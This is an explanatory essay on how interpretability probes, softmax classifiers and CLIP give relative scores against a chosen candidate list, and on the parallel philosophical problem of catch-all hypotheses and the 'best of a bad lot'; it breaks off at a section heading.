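# Relative and absolute evidence when explanations are scored against a chosen set of candidates

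## What is the difference between a relative score and an absolute one?

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a neural network. Many of its tools score the network's internal state against a list of candidates that a person has chosen, such as emotions, objects or kinds of behaviour. A relative score measures how well a candidate fits compared with the others on the list. An absolute score measures how well it fits by a standard that does not depend on the others. When nothing on the list fits, one candidate still ranks first and can have a high relative score, even though its absolute score is low.

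A display called *AI Mood Ring* shows how this happens. It runs on Qwen3-14B, a fairly small language model, and colours each token (a word or piece of one) in the model's text by one of seven emotions: joy, love, sadness, surprise, disgust, fear and anger. At each token, every layer of the model computes a vector of 5,120 numbers, called its activation. For each emotion, the display uses a concept vector, a direction in the same space that its makers take to stand for the emotion. They found it by contrasting prompts that call for the emotion with prompts that call for its opposite. The emotion's score is the dot product of the activation and the concept vector, calculated by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The more the activation points along the concept vector, the higher the score. The emotion with the highest score gives the token its colour.

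The display colours each token by whichever of seven emotions scores highest, so every digit in a line of arithmetic gets a colour. Its makers ran prompts from several categories, including mathematics and coding, and counted the percentage of tokens that each emotion dominated. Poetry had many more sad tokens and the most love. Requests meant to make the model break its rules raised the shares of fear and joy. Mathematics and code had similar percentages. The differences between categories carry information, since a vector that tracked sadness ought to score highest more often in poems. But the seven percentages must add up to 100 in every category, so a larger share for sadness could mean more sadness or less of the other six.

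The list also affects the scores less visibly, by changing the vectors themselves. The seven vectors started out close together, so the makers removed from each one whatever it shared with the other six. Adding an eighth emotion, such as boredom, would generally change the other seven vectors and their scores, even with the same language model. The makers also read each emotion at its own layer, the one where its vector is longest, and did not rescale the vectors, so the seven scores have no common scale. They acknowledge much of this. Their list of limitations includes an arbitrary choice of emotions and a noisy metric, and they call the work a "fun weekend project".

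### Two questions

A relative score indicates which candidate explanation fits best, while an absolute score indicates whether any of them is correct. The display shows only relative scores, which are useful only if the correct explanation is among the candidates.

The seven emotions are the display's candidate set, meaning the list of concepts, labels or hypotheses against which a tool scores a state. An out-of-set case is an input or state for which no candidate in the set is correct. Arithmetic may well be out of set for the seven emotions, but the colours can't show whether it is, because the display would produce a coloured line whether the model had some trace of joy on reaching the answer or nothing like an emotion at all.

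Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, formally separate the two questions. They mainly study rare disease diagnosis, where a program ranks thousands of diseases against a patient's symptoms and somebody has to decide whether to trust the top one. They give each case two labels, one for whether the top candidate is correct and one for whether the set contains any correct candidate. The set can contain the right answer even when the top candidate is wrong, since the right answer may be ranked tenth. Systems routinely make both decisions by putting a threshold on the top score. Jiang and colleagues argue that the decisions need different signals, because comparing candidates cancels whatever raises or lowers all their scores together, and that shared level can indicate whether any of them fits.

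They tested this on a search task, in which a retrieval system ranks 5,183 scientific abstracts by relevance to each of 300 claims. They measured each signal by its AUROC, the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The gap between the first and second scores reached 0.836 for telling whether the top abstract was relevant, compared with 0.764 for the first score alone. Then they hid a random part of the collection, so that some claims had no relevant abstract left. The gap was the worst of three signals for telling whether a claim still had one, at 0.647 to 0.696 depending on how much was hidden, compared with 0.696 to 0.738 for the other two. None of these results is good enough to rely on, but the signal that did better on the first question did worst on the second.

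The disease data could not have shown this, because its candidates always include the correct diagnosis. Even if a tool does very well on such a benchmark, its users will not know what its scores look like when the correct answer is missing.

This matters for safety because developers want to build monitors that read a model's internal states during use and raise an alarm when a score crosses a threshold. A false attribution can trigger a false alarm or lead an engineer to look for the wrong fault. A dangerous state missing from the candidate list goes unreported or is reported as the most similar candidate.

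### One softmax or many probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from activations. Most are linear, meaning they multiply the activation $x$ by weights $w$ and add a constant $b$ to get a single number. A list of $K$ concepts gives $K$ such numbers, and there are two common ways to turn them into values that look like probabilities.

One way treats the concepts as rivals. Each gets a logit $z_i$, its unnormalized score, and the softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides by their sum:

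$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The results are positive and add up to one, so a concept can gain only what the others lose. The other way gives each concept a yes/no probe of its own, and passes each score $s_i$ separately through the sigmoid function:

$$\sigma(s_i) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s_i}}$$

These outputs need not add up to anything. All of them can be high at once, and all of them can be low.

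Suppose that three yes/no probes, for joy, fear and anger, give scores of −3, −4 and −5 on some token (the numbers are invented).

| | Joy | Fear | Anger | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | −3 | −4 | −5 | |
| Separate sigmoids | 5% | 2% | 1% | 7% |
| One softmax over the three | 67% | 24% | 9% | 100% |

(The sigmoid figures seem to add up to 8 because they are rounded.) Read separately, the three probes each strongly indicate that their candidate is absent. The softmax turns the same scores into shares of a total and gives joy two thirds. Both rows rank the candidates in the same order, but applying a threshold (a fixed number that a score must pass) to the softmax row can't show whether joy is present at all.

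The right design depends partly on whether the labels can apply together. *NepEMO* (2025), a study of Nepali posts on Reddit, uses both designs. A post can be both fearful and sad, so each emotion has its own sigmoid classifier with a threshold such as 0.5, and a post can receive no emotion label. Positive, negative and neutral sentiment exclude one another, so the sentiment classifier chooses one. By that reasoning, the mood display treats emotions as mutually exclusive, like sentiment, because it picks one emotion for each token.

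There are still practical reasons to prefer the softmax. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) compared the two designs on language-model activations, found that separate probes were worse at telling one class from all the rest, and used the softmax from then on. It also points out that adding the same vector to every concept's weights in a softmax probe leaves the probabilities unchanged. The overall level of the logits is therefore arbitrary, so running them through sigmoids after training can't recover absolute scores.

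*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) gives some idea of how the choice affects measurements. On two small language models, yes/no probes were nearly perfect on their own concepts and at chance on all others. Probes that shared a softmax were also at chance on unrelated concepts, but fell below chance on rival values of their own concept, such as one subject domain against another. Competition for a fixed total would produce this pattern, but the result is weak evidence about the softmax itself, because rival values also exclude one another in the data and the two sets of probes read different layers.

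### What a yes/no probe compares

Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, built yes/no probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy to monitor language models with little computation. They count a concept as present when its probe's output is above 0.5 and absent when it is below. On Llama-3-8B, an open model, the ambition probe classified about 91% of test examples correctly at a middle layer. They also tracked its output word by word through 50 stories of 32 sentences each, in which only the two sentences that join the paragraphs imply ambition. On average, the output rose above 0.5 in those two sentences and fell below it in the rest. When they ran the ambition and investigation probes together on one text, the probes could detect both concepts in the same sentence, each on its own words.

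The ambition probe clearly improves on the mood display because it can give a negative result, and its score doesn't change if someone also runs an envy probe. But this may not be enough to call the score absolute without qualification.

What a "no" from the probe means depends on its training examples, which people chose. Abdelwahab and colleagues had a language model write them in pairs, modelled on sentences from old books. In one pair, a man announces that he aims to reach a million followers this year, and a woman posts that she needs her followers to see something. The instructions for the negative examples asked for text about people that involved neither ambition nor its opposite. This was sensible, because with idle characters as negatives, the probe might have learned to separate the ambitious from the lazy. But it means that 0.5 marks a boundary between ambitious people and people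 doing something else, and a table of prime numbers belongs on neither side. The probe will still give the table a score between 0 and 1, and nothing in its training ensured that the score would be low. The stories can't be used to check this, because their instructions also required human subjects. Abdelwahab and colleagues warn that accuracy on their test set may not carry over to truly unseen data.

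The formula makes the same point. Since $e^0 = 1$, the sigmoid can be written as

$$\sigma(s) = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + e^{0}}$$

which is a softmax over two candidates, "ambition" with logit $s$ and "no ambition" with its logit fixed at 0. A yes/no probe has a candidate set as well. Its second member is whatever the negative examples happened to have in common.

The positive examples can mislead too. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes the usual practice as finding the direction that best separates a concept from its absence, then taking the probe's prediction as the strength of the concept in that layer. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested that interpretation on an image classifier. For each of 148 concepts, they trained an ordinary probe, for horses, say, and collected images without a horse that it wrongly classified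 as containing one. They then trained a second probe with those images as its positive examples. Although the second probes had never seen the concepts they were tested on, they averaged 74% accuracy at detecting them, against 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. They did have some indirect information, because probes trained on the real concepts had selected their examples. Even so, much of what the first probe detects as "horse" seems to be things that tend to go with horses, so a positive result falls short of absolute evidence that a horse is present.

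The two-candidate problem is especially plain in probes for truth, because "true" and "false" sound as if they cover every case. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) tested such probes on statements about places that do not exist, such as the claim that the city of Staakess is in Marbate. A language model cannot have learned anything about Staakess, so neither label applies. The paper added a procedure that lets a probe abstain when a score falls outside the range found for true and false statements. But on Llama-3-8B, most of the statements about invented cities scored inside that range, and the probe confidently labeled them true or false. It also gave confident labels to words like "the" and "of" in the middle of a sentence, before the sentence had claimed anything.

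Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's remedy is a third class, "neither", with its own training examples. Across 16 language models, the three-way probes did substantially better than the two-way ones. But "neither" is also a candidate, and someone had to choose its examples too, which were sentences with made-up names. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad would like to see the approach tested on more natural gaps in a model's knowledge, such as facts from after its training ended.

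## Why can normalization make a weak match look certain?

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between the logits. If every candidate's logit falls by the same amount, the probabilities don't change, so three weak matches can produce the same confident result as three strong ones.

To see why, add a constant $c$ to every logit. Each $e^{z_i}$ becomes $e^{z_i + c}$, which equals $e^c e^{z_i}$, and the factor $e^c$ cancels:

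$$\frac{e^{z_i + c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + c}} = \frac{e^c \, e^{z_i}}{e^c \sum_j e^{z_j}} = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula shows which piece of information goes missing:

$$\log p_i = z_i - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The last term, the log-sum-exp, is the same for every candidate. For $K$ candidates, it lies between the largest logit and the largest logit plus $\log K$, so it roughly measures how well the best candidate matches. Adding $c$ to every logit also adds $c$ to the log-sum-exp, so the probabilities don't change. The probabilities alone therefore give only the gaps between logits, and recovering the logits themselves also requires the log-sum-exp.

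### An example with CLIP

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced OpenAI's CLIP, which turns an image and a piece of text into two vectors and compares them by the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. To classify an image, a user supplies a text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP multiplies each text's cosine by a number fixed in training and applies a softmax to the results. *Enabling Calibration in the Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (Levine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard multiplier as 100.

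Suppose that the labels are dog, wolf and fox, and that two photos have the following cosines (the numbers are illustrative).

| | Dog | Wolf | Fox | Log-sum-exp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photo A, cosines | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.27 | |
| Photo A, logits | 30 | 28 | 27 | 30.17 |
| Photo B, cosines | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.17 | |
| Photo B, logits | 20 | 18 | 17 | 20.17 |
| Either photo, probabilities | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 | |

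Photo A might show a dog and photo B a teapot, but the softmax gives both a probability of 0.84 for "dog". Their scores differ only in the log-sum-exp, which the softmax removes.

A drop of 0.10 is large for CLIP, whose cosines generally run from about 0 to about 0.4 (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021). Their paper, *CLIPScore*, also showed that the cosine is informative without other captions to compare. It measures caption quality as the cosine between an image and one caption, multiplied by 2.5, with negative values set to 0. This measure agreed with a set of expert ratings better than the earlier measures listed in the paper, although those used four or five human-written captions per image. A softmax over a single caption would always give 1, regardless of how well the caption fit the image.

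### Does the lost term mean anything?

In CLIP, the score before normalization carries at least some absolute evidence of a match, because the system computes each cosine separately from one image and one text. The logits of a classifier trained through a softmax may not carry this evidence, because the training loss depends only on the probabilities and so stays the same if all the logits for an input rise or fall by the same amount.

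When researchers train one network to imitate the logits of several others, irrelevant differences in the logits' overall level cause trouble. As *Logit-Based Ensemble Distribution Distillation for Robust Autoregressive Sequence Uncertainties* (2023) points out, networks that agree on the probabilities can have very different logits. The method therefore first subtracts the log-sum-exp from each network's logits. Subtracting the largest logit or the average would have been just as valid.

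*Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the overall level of a language model's logits is valuable. It compares a question that a model saw three times in training, with a different answer each time, to one it saw 3,000 times, with the same three answers equally common. The probabilities would be the same, but the model has far more evidence in the second case, and Ma and colleagues expect its logits to be higher. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) also uses raw logits, on the grounds that softmax "eliminates absolute evidence scale".

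Part of Ma and colleagues' argument is doubtful, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the training loss unchanged. They acknowledge that logits of 20 and 18 give the same probabilities as 30 and 28, but they rewrite the loss as a sum that includes a penalty on the size of the logits, and conclude that training limits their overall level. The rewritten terms still add up to the original loss, so the penalty doesn't make the loss depend on that level. If the level does track experience, there must be another reason, such as how the network's structure ties the logits together. Their better evidence is that uncertainty estimates built on the largest logits were useful in later tasks.

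Developers can also train a model so that the overall level of its logits carries information. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2019) describes this level as an extra degree of freedom and adds a training objective that raises the log-sum-exp for inputs that resemble the training data. Some detectors of unfamiliar inputs use energy scores, which are based on a related idea. The top probability is a poor substitute for the log-sum-exp. *E-LANG* (2022), which decides whether a small or a large language model should handle an input, notes that the logarithm of the top probability is the top logit minus the log-sum-exp. Familiar inputs tend to raise both, so the subtraction hides much of the change.

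*Recognition Awareness* (Katanyukul and Nakjai, 2021) treats each softmax output as the probability of a class given that the input belongs to one of the listed classes. On this reading, 0.84 for photo B means that if the photo shows a dog, a wolf or a fox, it is probably a dog. That may be true even if the photo actually shows a teapot with a snout-like spout. The mistake lies in ignoring the condition and concluding that the photo probably shows a dog, rather than in the softmax itself. It is easy to make the same mistake with Bayesian posteriors.

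### Temperature

The probabilities depend on the multiplier as much as on the cosines. Researchers usually describe the multiplier by its inverse, the temperature, which divides the scores before the softmax. CLIP's multiplier of 100 corresponds to a temperature of 0.01. The name comes from physics. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recounts that Boltzmann used the same kind of formula for the energies of gas molecules. Here are the probabilities for either photo at other settings.

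| Multiplier | Temperature | Dog | Wolf | Fox |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

Multiplying cosines by 100 turns a gap of 0.02 between two of them into a gap of 2 between logits, which makes dog $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable as wolf. With a multiplier of 1, the same gap would make the two almost equally probable.

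CLIP learned its multiplier in training, and *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reports capping it at 100 to keep training stable, not to make the probabilities trustworthy. Levine and colleagues found that the resulting probabilities often did not match CLIP's accuracy. For two versions of the model, dividing the logits by a further 1.35 or 1.55 gave roughly the best match. In the example, dividing by 1.5 would lower the probability of dog from 0.84 to 0.71, but it would do so for both photos, because the softmax cancels the overall level of the scores at any temperature.

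Logits can get larger without changing the probabilities, which depend only on the gaps between logits. *Robust Calibration of Large Vision-Language Adapters* (2024) proves that adding the same positive constant to a set of non-negative logits increases their norm but leaves the probabilities unchanged. Multiplying the logits by a number greater than 1 widens the gaps, so the probabilities sharpen. According to *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022), ordinary classifier training encourages larger logits and so causes overconfidence. Even after a network classifies a training example correctly, it can still reduce its loss by widening the gaps.

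### Adding and removing candidates

The ratio of two softmax probabilities depends on those two candidates alone:

$$\frac{p_i}{p_j} = e^{z_i - z_j}$$

Each probability depends on the whole list. If the user deletes "dog", wolf rises from 0.11 to 0.73 and fox from 0.04 to 0.27, even though the photo is the same and wolf is still about 2.7 times as probable as fox. For photo A, deleting the label turns a correct answer into a fairly confident wrong one.

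Adding labels has the opposite effect. A fourth label, coyote, with a cosine 0.01 above dog's would get a normalized score of 0.70 and leave dog with 0.26. Enough poor matches can have a similar effect. If the user adds 997 labels to photo A's list, each with a cosine of 0.25 compared with dog's 0.30, dog's normalized score falls from 0.84 to 0.13. A threshold of 0.5 therefore means different things for lists of different lengths.

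Duplicates split the score. If "hound" joins the original list and has the same cosine as "dog", each gets 0.46, and both would now fall below a threshold of 0.5. Ma and colleagues found a natural case of this in Llama 2. When they asked it to name a US president, the most probable first name received only 0.377, because the model had learned many correct answers. A question about the future of the universe got a high probability, apparently because the model had learned only one hypothesis. So the top probability can be low because several candidates fit well, or high because the list has only one plausible entry.

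### Pairs and rankings

A yes/no probe's sigmoid is, as noted earlier, a softmax over two candidates with one logit fixed at 0. Subtracting $z_2$ from both logits puts any two-way softmax in the same form:

$$p_1 = \sigma(z_1 - z_2)$$

Wolf gets a probability of 0.73 against fox whether their logits are 28 and 27 or 18 and 17, because the probability is $\sigma(1)$, the sigmoid of the difference between them. The softmax compares wolf's logit with fox's, which changes with every input, whereas the probe compares its logit with a fixed 0. Longer lists work much the same way, since each probability is the sigmoid of a candidate's logit minus the log-sum-exp of its rivals' logits.

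A ranking discards the gaps between scores as well as their absolute level. The softmax preserves the order of the logits, so, as *Dive into Deep Learning* notes, the top class can be found without computing it. Probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 give the same ranking as 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. A tool that shows only the top class, as the emotion display does, also hides the second-ranked class.

### Why scaling an input up makes a classifier certain

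The examples so far took the gaps between logits as given. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a common kind of network produces very large gaps on inputs far from its training data. These networks use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged.

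At any input, each ReLU in the network is either on and passes its number through, or off and gives zero. As long as none of them switches, the network only multiplies and adds, so every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The on/off patterns therefore divide the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with its own linear formula.

Now take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. The point $\alpha x$ moves outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points of a region stays inside it, so a line that has left a region can never come back. Since there are finitely many regions, the point must eventually enter one that it never leaves. There, the logit of class $k$ is

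$$z_k = \alpha \, (v_k \cdot x) + a_k$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed. The gap between two classes is $\alpha \, (v_k - v_l) \cdot x$ plus a constant. Unless the two slopes are exactly equal, the gap grows without limit as $\alpha$ grows, and the probability of the class with the steepest slope approaches 1.

For instance, if the slopes for three classes are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the constants are zero, the top probability is 0.39 at $\alpha = 1$, 0.84 at $\alpha = 10$ and above 0.9999 at $\alpha = 50$. Scaling the input has the same effect as raising CLIP's multiplier.

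The theorem requires that no two classes share the same $v$ within a region, which Hein and colleagues consider almost certain in a normally trained network. It holds for "almost any" input, rather than every input, because two classes can tie for the steepest slope along a few exceptional directions. It covers networks with convolutions, residual connections and the usual kinds of pooling. Changing the temperature does not help, because dividing a gap by a fixed number only delays its growth. Declining to answer when the top probability is low does not help either, because the top probability here is high.

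The more serious restriction is that $\alpha$ must be free to grow. Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not directly apply to images. Hein and colleagues tested the idea by scaling up random noise until a classifier was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and between 8 and 28 for three other networks. When they then clipped the scaled pixels to the permitted range, confidence stayed above 95% for at least 98.7% of the images. Extreme confidence is therefore possible on images with valid pixel values, although a camera would be unlikely to produce them.

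The choice of network matters too. Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks, whose units respond only to inputs near stored examples, give all classes nearly equal probabilities far from the data, because every unit's response fades to zero there and the logits become equal. Networks with layer normalization, which rescales the activations inside a network and which many language models use in some form, are another exception. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that a single such layer keeps the expected output bounded at any distance from the data. The proof covers infinitely wide networks trained to predict numbers, and small real networks behaved the same way.

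Bounded logits can still give near-certainty. With two candidates, a logit gap of 6.9 is enough for 99.9% probability. In CLIP, where cosines can't exceed 1, a cosine difference of only 0.07 produces that gap. A linear softmax probe on raw activations has unbounded logits. It is the simplest case of the theorem, with a single region, so an unusually long activation will give a confident reading in almost any direction unless the researcher rescales activations first.

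### When a missing answer comes out flat

Normalization does not always produce high confidence. If the top logit is ahead of each of its $K - 1$ rivals by the same gap $g$, its probability is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\,e^{-g}}$$

To reach a probability of 0.9, the gap must be about 2.9 with three candidates and 9.1 with a thousand, which for CLIP are cosine differences of 0.03 and 0.09. An out-of-set case gets nearly equal probabilities when it matches all the candidates about equally, however well or badly. If it matches one candidate better than the rest, and the margin is large enough for the temperature and the length of the list, that candidate gets most of the probability. For example, given a list of dog, teapot and aeroplane, a photo of a jackal would probably get a high probability for dog.

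*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) explains why trained image classifiers often give flatter probabilities for unfamiliar images. A logit is the product of the length of the network's last activation, the length of the class's weight vector and the cosine of the angle between them. The activation's length therefore acts like CLIP's multiplier. A network learns features that distinguish its classes, and unfamiliar images tend to contain fewer of these features or unusual combinations of them, so the activation is shorter or less aligned with any class's weight vector. Pearce and colleagues think the scaling argument is misleading here because making a digit brighter is an odd way to create an unfamiliar image.

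Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a similar drift on eight datasets, one of them text. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions moved towards the best prediction possible without using the input. Activations shrank in the later layers until the network's built-in constants mostly determined the output. Some inputs didn't follow this pattern, including those designed to fool the network. For a classifier, the best prediction without the input is the frequency of each label in the training data. If nine in ten training examples were harmless, a network that fell back on its constants would give "harmless" a probability of 0.9, so its default would look like a confident finding.

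The drift is also incomplete. Hein and colleagues trained a classifier on ten kinds of object and showed it photos of house numbers. Its average top probability fell from 0.95 on its own test images to 0.80, still far above the 0.10 that equal probabilities would give. Pearce and colleagues trained networks on five image collections and used the evenness of the softmax output to separate each collection from the other four. The average AUROC was 0.884, where 1 is perfect separation. They attributed 0.042 of the shortfall mainly to unfamiliar images falling in regions where the network is confident, and a larger part, 0.074, to unfamiliar images whose final activations overlapped with those of training images, as when a network took ankle boots for digits. In those cases even the raw logits would not show that the right answer was missing from the candidates.

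Results with CLIP give some reason for caution about blaming the softmax. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, found that images whose class is not on the list tend to have nearly equal cosines with all the labels. They applied a softmax with a multiplier of 1 and set a threshold that accepted 95% of images whose class was on the list. The threshold wrongly accepted 0.3% of unrelated images when the list had ten classes and 33% when it had a hundred, partly because a longer list is more likely to include something similar.

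In *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) classified 50,000 images with a list of 1,000 labels, then again with each image's correct label removed. They measured how well various scores separated the correct answers in the first run from the inevitable errors in the second. For CLIP, the top softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.797, compared with 0.722 for the top raw cosine, which does not depend on the other labels. The softmax probability also did better in the four other models where they compared the two.

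This seems to conflict with the earlier search task, where comparing candidates removed useful information about whether any of them fitted. The likely explanation is that the level shared by all the candidates' scores has several causes. A blurred photo of a dog might have lower cosines with every label than a sharp photo of a teapot does, and subtracting the log-sum-exp corrects for that. When the level mostly reflects how well the candidates fit, subtracting it removes that information. A raw cosine doesn't depend on the other labels, but a threshold on it is only useful if cosines from different images are comparable.

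## Is evidence always a comparison between hypotheses?

A softmax removes the information about how well its candidates fit overall. On one influential view of evidence, this loses no evidence, because data can only support one hypothesis over another.

### The law of likelihood

The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the observed data. According to the law of likelihood, which the philosopher Ian Hacking set out in 1965, data support one hypothesis over another if they are more probable under the first, and the ratio of the two likelihoods measures how strong the support is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* lists the statisticians A. W. F. Edwards and Richard Royall and the philosopher Elliott Sober among the main defenders of this approach, known as likelihoodism. Likelihoodists don't use any notion of support for a hypothesis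 on its own.

Suppose a die lands on six 12 times in 20 rolls. The probability of exactly 12 sixes is about 0.0000135 if the die is fair, and about 0.00075 if it is loaded to land on six a quarter of the time. The ratio is 56, and Royall counted anything above 32 as strong evidence. So the data strongly favour the loaded die over the fair one, even though a die loaded this way would usually produce only about 5 sixes.

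The best argument for the law is that a low probability means little by itself. Any sequence of faces in 20 rolls of a fair die has a probability of about 1 in 3.7 quadrillion, so every sequence would count against fairness if improbability alone were enough. A low likelihood counts against a hypothesis only when some other hypothesis gives the data a higher probability. The law is also practical, because people who disagree about how plausible the hypotheses were beforehand can still agree on the likelihood ratio.

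Hacking later rejected the law, partly because of an example about captured tanks. The enemy numbers its tanks from 1 upwards, and soldiers capture number 2,176. The hypothesis with the highest likelihood is that the enemy made exactly 2,176 tanks, because a larger total makes that number less probable. Hardly anyone would believe that hypothesis. A likelihoodist can answer that support differs from belief, and that the evidence for 2,176 tanks over twice as many is only 2 to 1. This seems right, but then the law doesn't tell anyone what to believe about the tanks, or whether the die lands on six a quarter of the time.

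### The catch-all hypothesis

Bayesians do assign probabilities to single hypotheses. They start with a prior probability for each and use Bayes' theorem to combine it with the likelihood:

$$P(H_i \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid H_i)\,P(H_i)}{\sum_j P(D \mid H_j)\,P(H_j)} = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad z_i = \log P(D \mid H_i) + \log P(H_i)$$

The resulting posterior probability is a softmax whose logits are log-likelihood plus log-prior. The denominator equals the total probability of the data only if the hypotheses cover every possibility. With equal priors for the two dice, the loaded die gets a posterior of 98.2%, assuming the die is one of these two.

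The usual fix is to add a catch-all hypothesis, which the philosopher Abner Shimony defined in 1970 as the complement of all the hypotheses anyone has seriously proposed. Here it would be "the die has some other chance of landing on six". In the table, it has a prior of 1%, and the rest is split equally between the two dice.

| | Fair | Loaded (1/4) | Something else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of 12 sixes | 0.0000135 | 0.00075 | 0.048 |
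| Posterior without the catch-all | 1.8% | 98.2% | |
| Posterior with the catch-all | 0.8% | 43.5% | 55.7% |

A hypothesis that started at 1% is now the most probable of the three. The ratio between the two dice is still 56, as it must be in a softmax.

The figure of 0.048 is the weak point. It assumes that every chance of a six between 0 and 1 is equally likely, which makes every count from 0 to 20 equally probable, at 1/21 each. Other assumptions are just as easy to defend. If "something else" meant a die that lands on six half the time, the catch-all would get 76%. If it meant a die that lands on six less often than normal, the catch-all would get almost nothing and the loaded die would be back at 98%. A die at least has a known range of possible faults, but nobody can list everything that "some other disease" or "some concept that isn't on the list" could include, so there is no obvious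 way to calculate how probable they make the data.

Statisticians have long known about the difficulty. *G.A. Barnard* (2014) reproduces a discussion in which Dennis Lindley, a Bayesian, was content to give unspecified hypotheses some small probability ε and work within the remainder. George Barnard replied that ε could be anything up to 1, so "the normalization has gone west", and that a posterior from one experiment could then no longer be compared with one from another. The example supports both of them, because adding the catch-all leaves Lindley's comparison between the two dice intact but invalidates the 98%.

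When estimating the likelihood of a theory's denial, it is safe to ignore an implausible alternative only if it doesn't predict the data much better than the other alternatives do. Fitelson and Thomason (2008) discuss the shortcut of ignoring a catch-all with a small prior in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore*. In the example, the fair die makes up almost all of the denial of "loaded (1/4)", with a prior of 49.5% compared with the catch-all's 1%. Yet including the catch-all makes the data about 71 times as probable under the denial.

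### The best of a bad lot

Scientists often argue from explanations without calculating any probabilities. Inference to the best explanation is the rule that they should accept the hypothesis that would, if true, best explain the evidence. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected in 1989 that the best available explanation may be "the best of a bad lot". *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, including van Fraassen, 1997) points out that the rule can only choose among explanations that somebody has thought of, so it needs the further assumption that no explanation outside that group is as good as the best one in it.

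When nineteenth-century astronomers tried to explain why Mercury's orbit departed slightly from Newton's predictions, their candidate explanations didn't include the correct one. Urbain Le Verrier proposed an unseen planet near the sun, which was sensible because similar reasoning had led him to Neptune. The correct explanation was general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915.

Lipton (1993), in *Is the Best Good Enough?*, reconstructs the objection from two premises. The premises are that testing only ranks theories, though perhaps very reliably, and that scientists have no reason to think the true theory is among those they have come up with. The objection concludes that they can never have good reason to believe the top-ranked theory, much as knowing that a runner is the fastest in Britain is no reason to expect an Olympic gold medal. Lipton accepts that this would matter in practice.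 A doctor deciding whether to give a drug with serious side effects needs to know how likely it is to work, not just that it is likelier to work than any other drug.

The simpler of Lipton's two main replies is that scientists can compare a theory with its own denial. One of the two must be true, so if scientists rank reliably, the higher-ranked one is true, and the relative evaluation is also an absolute one. A sceptic might grant reliable ranking only among rival theories, but Lipton points out that any two rivals also involve a theory and its denial, since each entails that the other is false.

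The logic is sound, but the denial of a theory is a catch-all, and the die example shows how hard a catch-all is to rank. The argument assumes from the start that scientists can rank one. It would be unsafe to assume the same of a yes/no probe, because its "no" depends on the negative examples used to train it.

In the other, more ambitious reply, Lipton argues that the objection's two premises contradict each other. Scientists rank new theories using theories they already accept, which affect how they read their instruments and what they find plausible. If those background theories were mostly false, the ranking would be unreliable. But the background theories won earlier rankings, so ranking can be reliable now only if the truth was often among the earlier candidates.

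This may work for science as a whole, but it is less convincing for a tool with a fixed list. Such a tool can rank the candidates well just because people trained and tested it on cases where the list contained the answer.

Kyle Stanford's *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) shifted the debate to the historical record. Stanford argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives that their evidence supported about as well as the theories they held, and that later scientists accepted some of those alternatives. If so, today's scientists have some reason to doubt that their own lists of candidates are complete. This problem of unconceived alternatives is more specific than a general doubt about induction, because it applies most strongly where people have overlooked good candidates before.

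Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, proposed restricting the rule so that scientists may infer the best explanation only once they have certain justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations. This usually happens fairly late in an inquiry. The restriction avoids the problem of a bad lot by requiring evidence about the list of candidates before anyone uses the ranking. Stanford's history suggests that such evidence can be hard to get.

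### Testing a hypothesis without a rival

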